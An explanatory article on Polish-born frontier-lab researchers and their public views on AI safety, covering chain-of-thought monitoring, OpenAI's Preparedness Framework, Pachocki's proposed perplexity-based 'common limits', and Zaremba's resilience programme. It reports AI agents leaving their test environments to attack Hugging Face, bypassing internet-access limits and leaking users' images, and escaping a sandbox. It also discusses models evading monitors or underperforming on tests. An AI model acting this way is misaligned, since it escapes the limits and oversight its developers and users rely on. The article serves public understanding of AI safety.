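# Polish-born researchers at frontier AI labs and their public views on AI safety

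## The researchers and their views on safety up to 2025

Researchers born in Poland have held senior posts at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, since its early years. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Six Polish-born people who work or have worked at such labs have spoken or written publicly about whether the technology is safe, and some of them have had a say in what OpenAI trains and releases.

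Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI. He ran its robotics team, moved on to language and code models, and now heads work on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm. "AI resilience" is his term for society's defences against AI risks, beyond the safety of the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki joined OpenAI in 2017 and has been chief scientist since May 2024, so he decides which lines of research the company pursues. Szymon Sidor, a technical fellow, has worked alongside him for most of that time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, credits the two with leading GPT-4's pretraining.

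Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set up OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks. Łukasz Kaiser co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and later worked on reasoning at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak is the only professional safety specialist of the six. He was first author of a widely signed safety paper in 2025 and lost his job in autumn 2026.

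Programming contests and Zaremba's persistence explain some of the clustering. In a Polish interview, This is IT's *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga* (2025), Pachocki recalled that Zaremba wrote to him for some time, first from Facebook's AI lab and then from OpenAI. Pachocki thought Zaremba planned to recruit people who had done well in programming contests.

The claim that Sidor co-founded OpenAI is wrong. OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 and listed Zaremba, but not Sidor, among the founding members. OpenAI's later post *Team update* names both Sidor and Pachocki among the new hires joining a staff of 45. In November 2017, Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017) identified Greg Brockman as a co-founder and Sidor as a research scientist.

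### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and some of the six have changed theirs over the years. The founders of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that AI might reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". They found it hard to imagine how much good such a system could do, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if built or used incorrectly.

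Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what is right by human standards. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means that the system tries to accomplish the goal someone has set for it. Value alignment means that it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

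A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. These steps are its chain of thought, and chain-of-thought monitoring means reading them to check what the model is doing and why. One reason to expect the steps to be informative is that developers reward the model for its results and leave the steps alone, so training gives it no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw this possibility while it was developing its first reasoning models. It hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, the first one it released, mainly to protect the steps from later pressure to make them presentable. He concedes that a bad tendency that needs no written reasoning may never show up in the chain of thought.

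### Zaremba's early arguments

Zaremba has the longest public record on safety of the six. In a 2021 podcast interview, he argued that companies should release AI systems in small increments and let the public probe each one. People outside the company would find fundamental problems that its builders had missed, and the company could fix them before releasing a more powerful version. He was worried about AGI and proposed gradual release as a way to avoid facing all its problems at once.

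The argument depends on each model being only slightly more capable than the last. If one is far more capable, the public faces the full effects of its faults while still discovering them. The argument also works best for faults that ordinary use reveals. A model that behaves well until the stakes are high would seem safe for a long time.

Zaremba saw a need for safeguards besides release. In Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*, an interview he gave soon after closing the robotics team, he compared AI safety to airplane safety, which has many layers. Filtering the training data might be one layer, human feedback another, and a final check by the model a third. He also recalled that when OpenAI began, anyone who raised safety seemed "pretty much crazy", and people compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

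The interviewer asked Zaremba about the contrast between OpenAI's safety mission and its best-known results, which were demonstrations of capability. Zaremba replied that safety and capability were hard to separate. He said the company's work on scaling had grown out of an attempt to foresee what building AGI would take, which he counted as safety work. He also said that training on human feedback had begun as a way to tell a model what is good and what is bad, and had turned out to make models more useful. He suggested that safety and capability "may be the same thing", since a customer and a safety researcher both want a model they can control.

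There is some truth to this, and human feedback is a good example. But if work on scaling counts as safety work because it helps people see what is coming, then almost anything a frontier lab does can count, and the label is no longer much use for judging priorities.

On Gradient Dissent, he discussed the dangers in more detail. He expected AI to become enormously valuable first, then a threat to national security (for example, through armies of bots or the manipulation of voters), and finally an existential risk. People should keep the whole sequence in mind, he said, but worry mostly about its early parts. He declined to put a probability on the last stage and told two stories instead.

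In Zaremba's gloomy story, several organisations build superhuman AI because it is so valuable. People modify its code, and it modifies its own. Errors in code might turn an AI against people, much as small errors in DNA can turn a cell against its host in cancer. Among many altered systems, those with the strongest drive to spread persist. In the hopeful story, the AI cures diseases, builds technology for us and leaves for the stars. The interviewer objected that AI systems need not evolve as animals do and might settle into a stable balance. Zaremba granted that thousands of them might be benign, but thought one might turn out harmful by chance and nobody could predict how so many would interact.

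Zaremba later signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center launched the statement on 30 May 2023 with signatures from leading scientists and the heads of major labs, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Zaremba probably added his name after the launch, because an archived copy of the list from 31 May does not show him next to his fellow co-founder John Schulman, where he appears in later versions.

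The Center displays him among the prominent signatories, but not any of the other five. The full list has hundreds of names, so the others may be on it, and a missing signature would be only weak evidence of disagreement.

### Preparedness and the board crisis, 2023 and 2024

In mid-2023, an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced Pachocki and Sidor that reasoning models would scale. The public heard of their alarm only later. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that the two spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", and wondering how to alert people. He was writing three years later, in an essay arguing for caution, so his account is poor evidence of what either man would have said publicly in 2023.

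In October of that year, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team led by Mądry. According to The Information, the team would evaluate models for "catastrophic risks" before the public could use them.

The team was a few weeks old when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. By that night Pachocki, then director of research, had told associates he was resigning, as had Mądry and Sidor. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman a new research unit, and Brockman publicly named the three as part of its initial leadership. The unit was never formed. Altman returned to OpenAI within the week, and the three stayed.

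The resignations show whom the three sided with, but their reasons are much less clear, since the reports of that night gave none in their own words. Their leaving doesn't establish that the board was cautious about safety and they were impatient. One of the three was running the company's catastrophic-risk team, and people also resign out of loyalty or because they think a board has handled a decision badly. Pachocki also had ties to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. When Sutskever left the following May, Pachocki thanked him as a mentor who had introduced him to deep learning, as Science in Poland's *Polish computer scientist announced as Chief Scientist at OpenAI* reported.

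Mądry's team brought out the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. This is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on the politics and economics of AI, it focused on four kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity
- persuasion
- model autonomy, the ability of a system to act for itself without human control
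- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

In each category a model received a score of low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after them. Its overall score was its highest score in any category. In the weapons category, a medium score meant that the model gave experts meaningfully better help. A high score meant that it could enable someone with only basic training in a relevant field to create a threat. A model could score critical by, for example, carrying out the whole process without human intervention.

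OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continuing to develop it only if that score was high or lower. A model that reached high before safeguards also required tighter security against theft. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence, the company's leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

This was fairly concrete for a voluntary policy. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results, so much depended on whether the person in charge of testing had enough standing to delay a release.

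In May 2024 two of the six gained senior responsibilities at OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) announced on 14 May that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. Altman told staff he was confident that Pachocki would lead them to "rapid and safe progress". Until then Pachocki had mostly worked on making systems more capable, directing the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. That month the company also closed its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling systems smarter than people, and created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Obsolete lists Pachocki and Mądry among the committee's original members.

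Mądry lost the Preparedness post two months later. In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff that he would move to research on reasoning, which it called a "bigger role within the research organization". A person who had seen the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than his old one.

A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". Mądry's move came days before a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns at OpenAI.

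The company's account has some basis, since reasoning was about to become its main line of research and o1-preview came out that September. Mądry may well have moved closer to the centre of the technical work. The critics' complaint, however, was about who would now have the authority to say no, and a bigger research role does not answer that. Later events give their complaint some weight. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness but had left the post by April 2025. OpenAI then spread the work over several teams and put its advisory group in charge of governing it. A spokesperson said the group's rotating leadership was a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives.

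### 2025: monitoring, automated research and cross-testing

In July 2025, four of the six, all but Sidor and Kaiser, co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on AI safety with about forty authors from rival labs, universities and safety organisations. Korbak, then at the UK's AI Security Institute, was first author, joined by Pachocki, Mądry and Zaremba.

Korbak and colleagues argue that models which reason in human language offer an unusual opportunity for oversight, because overseers can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. They acknowledge that some misbehaviour will go undetected. They recommend more research on when the written reasoning can be trusted, and they want monitoring to supplement other safety methods, not replace them. They think developers should measure how easy each model is to monitor, publish the results, and consider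 them when deciding how to train and release the model.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (2025) calls the chance to monitor models by reading their reasoning fragile because nobody designed it to last. More training that rewards only results could make a model's written reasoning drift away from readable language. Training the reasoning to look good could teach the model to make it look harmless. Some new designs might reason internally, without producing text to read. Any of these changes could be attractive for ordinary commercial reasons, so the paper addresses developers in particular.

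Two weeks later, on 31 July, Pachocki and Sidor gave the first of two joint podcast interviews. Their colleague Mądry asked them on his series *Before AGI* how they had come to the field and where it was going. Both described themselves as converts. Sidor said that when he joined he had cared about the technology and not the mission, because talk of building AGI "sounded honestly a little bit BS". He remembered a company gathering at SpaceX where the host asked for a show of hands on how soon AGI would arrive. He and Pachocki smirked because they thought the answers were random noise.

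Pachocki had expected true machine reasoning to need decades of mathematical groundwork, but AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top players at the board game Go, made him reconsider. In Before AGI's *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), he said he expected progress to speed up over the next few years. He also drew a distinction that matters for monitoring between earlier models, which imitated how a person might work through a problem, and reasoning models, which had begun to develop their own ways of thinking, still in legible English.

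The episode opens with clips in which safety is discussed mostly as a question of power. In one, which the transcript attributes to Pachocki, the speaker says that an automated system able to invent new technology, and needing only a few people to run it, would have "very profound consequences for governance". Another clip contains a more reassuring argument, similar to Zaremba's in 2021, that incentives are partly aligned because making a capability useful requires being able to make it safe. But a system that is useful and safe in the sense of being perfectly obedient can still give a few people enormous power.

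The second conversation, OpenAI's *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), appeared on 15 August. Pachocki explained why he no longer found the usual definitions of AGI adequate. A few years earlier, conversing naturally, solving mathematics problems and doing research had seemed roughly the same distance away, but they had turned out to be quite distinct abilities. Models could already converse, and one had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a milestone he and Sidor had long discussed. He now preferred to ask whether AI could automate the discovery and production of new technology, which he thought was "not that far away".

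Sidor said GPT-4 had been his own "AGI moment" because it sometimes surprised him. He objected to headlines that treated an economic impact of 3 per cent as disappointing. He said the figure would have been practically zero ten years earlier, and he saw no reason why it should not be 10 per cent in a year and 20 per cent in two.

OpenAI had by then made an automated researcher a priority, and Pachocki said on the company's podcast that if AI can automate AI research, it can also help automate research on alignment and safety. But researchers would have to trust a system's alignment work before they had finished establishing that the system was aligned, and the system could easily become good at building stronger models before it became good at alignment research.

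Meanwhile, Zaremba was working on relations between the labs. On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Zaremba argued for the exchange in comments to the news site TechCrunch, saying that millions of people now used AI every day. He said the industry had to find a way to set common safety standards despite the billions invested and the competition for talent and users, which he did not expect to ease.

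Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning model o3 about as well aligned as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were more likely to comply with simulated requests for help causing serious harm. Most of the models from both companies flattered users or endorsed their mistaken beliefs to some degree.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but weaker than o3 at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of questions, while o3 and the smaller o4-mini answered far more but made more things up. Zaremba thought the right balance was probably somewhere in between.

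Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking, since each had built its tests around its own systems. The exchange was voluntary and covered models already on the market, so it could not have stopped a release, though it could find faults in the models.

Pachocki sounded less settled in the Polish interview with This is IT, published on 27 September. Asked whether he feared that AI would one day replace him, he said yes. He said the AI revolution could make the world more unstable than at any time since the invention of the atomic bomb, and that this caused him stress. He expected the next step, AI that could build useful programs, write books or make discoveries of its own, before the end of the following year.

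## 2026: Jakub Pachocki's case for slowing AI development

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher, able to complete larger projects on its own, by March 2028. As chief scientist, Pachocki is responsible for carrying out this plan. It leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems.

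In 2026, Pachocki argued publicly for slowing AI development. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated 28 July 2026. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. On 6 September he published *An Alien Mind*, which Altman reposted. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday at the company.

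By then, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pachocki cites the incident as an example of alignment training that only partly worked.

### *An Alien Mind*

Pachocki begins his argument with how AI is made, saying it is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times, using an enormous amount of computing power, and the result is a complex system that nobody specified. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a network, as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe what the whole network does. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments, and says their results sometimes surprise OpenAI and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

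Training also improves easily measured abilities faster than others, so a model's strengths differ from a person's. A system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, even if it doesn't match them at everything, and a lab may find it hard to tell when that has happened.

Pachocki concludes that nobody can assume a machine will adopt human principles or extend them to new cases as a person would. He therefore ranks value alignment above goal alignment. As models become more capable, they work in situations further from their training. They also have to keep to human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

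Pachocki describes two ways labs currently train for alignment and finds a weakness in each. One is reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another AI, rewards a model according to how well its behaviour matches a written set of principles. This works well in the average case, but it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

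The other approach relies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers add text meant to encourage good conduct, or steer the model towards the well-behaved characters it has already learned to imitate. But if a lab later trains the model hard enough on very difficult objectives, the model can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound decent but are adjusted to fit the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

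Pachocki writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he is concerned that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of general intelligence.

There is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning one that predicts how a model will apply what it has learned to new situations. Pachocki doubts that people will develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. Without such a theory, a lab has to observe how its models behave. He therefore considers the ability to check whether alignment training has worked "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves", at least for now. His later proposal rests on this reasoning.

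OpenAI's main bet here has been chain-of-thought monitoring, the method that he and his co-authors called fragile in 2025. He now writes that the company's evaluations show it can rely on the method less and less. He gives three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning.
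- Better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

He hopes to fix some of this, for instance with monitors that examine a network's internal activity as well as the text it produces. Still, he expects AI progress in general to be increasingly limited by how far monitoring can be trusted.

Pachocki sees the need for defence as the best argument for developing AI quickly. He says models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents and guard against dangers such as engineered pathogens. He accepts this argument and says defence will be a primary focus of what OpenAI deploys. But he does not think it excuses recklessness, and says that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes.

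The strength of the defence argument depends on what other developers do, because a defender needs a model roughly as good as the attacker's. That is a reason to train stronger models if others keep advancing, but a much weaker one if the leading labs slow down together, as Pachocki wants. Even then, defenders would have to deal with stolen or freely available models.

Pachocki wants labs to steer automated research towards alignment and monitoring, keep people involved, and coordinate to slow down when confidence in safety falls behind. He wants voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well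 enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", but he does not call for an immediate stop.

### Slowing down from the front

Pachocki directs the research that he wants the industry to slow, and he writes openly that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement. He says the company could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this lower priority, because self-improvement and automated alignment research feel more urgent.

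Pachocki's reasoning goes back to about 2017, when OpenAI concluded that results kept improving with more computing power. It sought far more computing power than it had planned because it thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He now applies the same reasoning to AI self-improvement, but denies that researchers should collectively choose to greatly accelerate the research.

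This reply has some merit. Only a lab with a frontier model can hold one back, or find out at first hand that monitoring is getting worse. A chief scientist who says so is also harder to dismiss than an outside critic. But every frontier lab can make the same argument, and if each stays at the front to have influence, the race continues even though they all say they would prefer a slower one. His reply is convincing only to the extent that he and OpenAI use their influence to get a slowdown, and *An Alien Mind* names no level of capability at which anyone should stop.

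### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs use a single score to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's scores, though he admitted this would show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the model's average error in doing this on text it has not seen:

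log-perplexity = the mean of −ln p(next token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here p(next token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it gave it a probability of one half.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula, with the "typical probability" being the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens.

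| Point in the series | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Next window | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

The steps look small for such large differences in ability. Pachocki's explanation is that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, only the harder ones remain. For example, to guess the next line of an unfamiliar program, a model has to work out something about what the programmer is trying to do.

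OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured the score on internal code that it kept out of training.

The scores have recently begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the series of 13 models. Until early 2026 log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February, it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would enter the next window in under five months and reach the bottom of it in about six. At the older rate, this would take roughly three to four years. The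 newer line is based on less than a year of data, so these estimates are rough, but they help explain why Pachocki wanted a rule soon. He wrote that a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as early as 2027.

He expects further transformative capabilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 window but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well in that range, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. He proposes that developers adopt a series of "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

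The design is attractive because it makes permission to continue depend on the ability he says is declining, but he left most of it open. He did not propose 0.70 or any other number as the first limit, and he did not say what the other measurements should be or how anyone would establish that a new monitoring method was good enough. He also did not say who would check the scores, what would happen to a developer that crossed the limit, or what everyone should do if the milestone was never reached.

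### Can a common limit work?

The same day, David Manheim (2026) raised a technical objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. He pointed out that labs cut text into tokens differently and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Using more tokens per word lowers the score per token without making the model any better.

Suppose two labs' models predict the same passage with the same total error of 250. If the first lab's system splits the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 250 ÷ 250 = 1.00. If the second lab's system splits it into 350, its log-perplexity is 250 ÷ 350 = 0.71. With a limit at 0.75, the first lab could continue and the second would have to stop, even though their models predict equally well.

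Labs could easily fix the arithmetic by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead. Boaz Barak and others who defended OpenAI's essay quickly replied that adjustment was not hard and that they were not making a specific proposal. Manheim agreed that the wording left room for a correction, but thought that in a good-faith effort at a common rule, other people should not have to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. The differences between test texts are harder to deal with. Each lab measures itself on its own code, which may be more or less predictable than another lab's, and no lab will readily give its private code to a rival.

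OpenAI's own series may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a concern that the figures might not correct for the new way of splitting text introduced with GPT-4o. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he grants that OpenAI has only a small amount of unseen text to test on. He thinks the scores are most useful, for now, for tracking one lab's models over time.

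Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gave the company's reply on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own curve in response. He agreed with Pachocki that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable, not their numbers.

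Kaplan considers the score an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as a limit, of which the most basic is that it takes no account of training after pretraining. He compared the scores of several OpenAI models with their results on Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
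| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but o1 scores far higher on the index because it learned to reason in later training. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan found the same pattern among Anthropic's models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. The index is Anthropic's own, so outsiders cannot verify the exact numbers. The basic point hardly depends on them, since OpenAI's reasoning models were a great advance that its pretraining scores barely reflect. Pachocki acknowledged this in his essay, which is presumably one reason he wrote "and other measurements".

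Another difficulty is that labs might cheat. They usually want their models to do well on tests, but under a limit a lab would want its model to look worse. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan warned a lab could change its training methods to worsen the score without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Manheim thinks the score is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a lab deliberately sabotages it.

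A score can also mislead when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models, because a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to be favoured. Suppose two models answer a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is right 80 per cent of the time and always 80 per cent confident, so its average error is 0.50. The second is right 85 per cent of the time but always 99 per cent confident, and its average error is 0.70 because confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

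Kaplan's last safety objection is that labs barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic's models practise in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, and the company says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki cannot easily reject this objection, because he warned in September that enough training on hard objectives can bend a model's good intentions. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore make the alignment problem worse, so a useful limit would also have to cover the finished model.

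Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, and a model that can tell it is being tested might do badly on purpose. Perplexity is cruder but simple to calculate, and labs can track it no matter how much of the research they automate.

Another critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, commented on Manheim's post that he would rather cap computing power than capabilities. He argued that a limit on models lets better methods accumulate, which could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when the limit ends or someone steals the methods. A METR commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes disagreed, arguing that perplexity is a better basis for a limit than computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

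### OpenAI's leaders and their own pause

Altman backed the November essay, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and said he hoped the field would agree to common limits. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to staff in early September about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Siddiqui was sceptical, and noted that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers for its most expensive ChatGPT plan.

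On 30 November Altman and Brockman published their own essay, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) summarises, drawing on TechCrunch. They proposed a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which the industry would adjust as it gained confidence in safety and alignment. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a fully aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They also said that companies should have to show they have suitable safeguards as their models pass each capability threshold, and that common standards would keep more careful companies from losing out to less careful ones.

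They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". TechCrunch reported that the pause followed a series of safety incidents. In one, an agent working on a search task bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. *Time* had already described a pause in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had halted frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The two reports may concern separate pauses or stages of a single one.

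Either way, OpenAI did hold back, which gives some support to Pachocki's claim that a leading lab can use its position for caution. But it paused after things had gone wrong, and it set its own terms for pausing and resuming. A common limit would have to bind labs before an incident, including labs that felt sure of their own safety.

In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* published on 7 December, Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point." Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI* that Pachocki said he worried most about an arms race leading to systems that are generally smarter than people and that people cannot really control. In September he had wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce the rules. The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either of OpenAI's November essays, while Kaplan's reply for Anthropic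 included evaluators working inside the labs.

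## 2026: Zaremba, Mądry, Korbak and Kaiser on the risks

Zaremba spent much of 2026 on how the rest of society should prepare for more capable models, whereas Pachocki's proposals are about how fast labs should build them. In March, Zaremba left frontier research to become head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, a role Granted AI described as new.

### Zaremba and AI resilience

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay the Foundation published in early June, Zaremba compares AI with fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet, which economists call general purpose technologies. He says each brought rapid innovation and dangers, and institutions had to race to catch up.

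He covers the history of electricity in the most detail. After Edison's Pearl Street Station lit up Manhattan in 1882, faulty wiring started fires and electrocuted workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving up electricity. They kept it and added layers of protection. Engineers introduced insulated wires and breakers, independent bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories tested equipment, and the industry adopted a National Electrical Code. Towns had dealt with fire in much the same way, through fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes.

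The layers in Zaremba's earlier comparison with airplane safety were all things a lab could do to its own model. Most of the layers he describes now are outside the lab. He writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome for society "depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem". He still considers alignment critical, but "only one part of the puzzle".

This seems right. A model that faithfully does what its user wants can help a malicious user, and one lab's well-aligned model does nothing to fix another lab's bad one. In an interview about the essay, Zaremba gave a different example: even the safest models would not solve the problem of people losing their jobs. The Foundation counts economic effects as part of resilience but handles them in a separate programme. Zaremba's own programme starts with four areas:

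- **Biology.** The Foundation wants to make it harder for malicious people to get the expertise, equipment and materials for a biological weapon, and to detect outbreaks earlier. It favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.
- **Cybersecurity.** Large companies can pay for AI-based defences themselves, so much of the money is meant for important organisations that can't.
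- **Model safety.** This covers alignment research, independent institutions to evaluate models, and public infrastructure for checking that they are safe in use.
- **Young people.** The first step is independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships.

The Foundation has announced three sums that are easy to confuse:

| Amount | What it is for | Timing, as of June 2026 |
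|---|---|---|
| More than $130 million | AI resilience grants | The Foundation was finalising them |
| More than $1 billion | Several programmes, including resilience | Expected over the next year |
| $25 billion | AI resilience and life sciences together | "In the years ahead" |

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists the programmes sharing the $1 billion: life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and others still to come. The Foundation has not given resilience a fixed share of the $25 billion. When it made its first grants under its present name, it had also not said how quickly it would spend that money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. In his essay, Zaremba promised details of the $130 million soon but named no recipients, so the essay gives little idea of which approaches he is backing.

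Zaremba's comparison of AI with older technologies is less convincing than the list of projects. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath (2026) in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. He said the same of electricity and concluded that "we need to be resilient to the outcomes". Heath thought the word "resilience" was telling because it implies that AI's advance is inevitable and that people can only withstand it.

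The comparison with fire safety is limited because fire has no goals and doesn't learn to get around a building code. Zaremba's own section on model safety describes systems that might break out, deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design. Defences against such systems could fail in ways that fire doors don't. Unlike fire, AI can also be at least partly aligned, which is why the Foundation plans to pay for alignment research.

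In the essay, Zaremba himself identifies speed as another difference. He writes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while AI is developing in years. People worked out many of the old protections after disasters and had time to rebuild and try again. He concludes that society must build its defences alongside the technology.

One could equally conclude that the technology should slow down until the defences are ready, as Pachocki argued three months later. Zaremba doesn't discuss this in his essay. The two approaches go together well, since a slowdown helps much more if someone uses the time to prepare.

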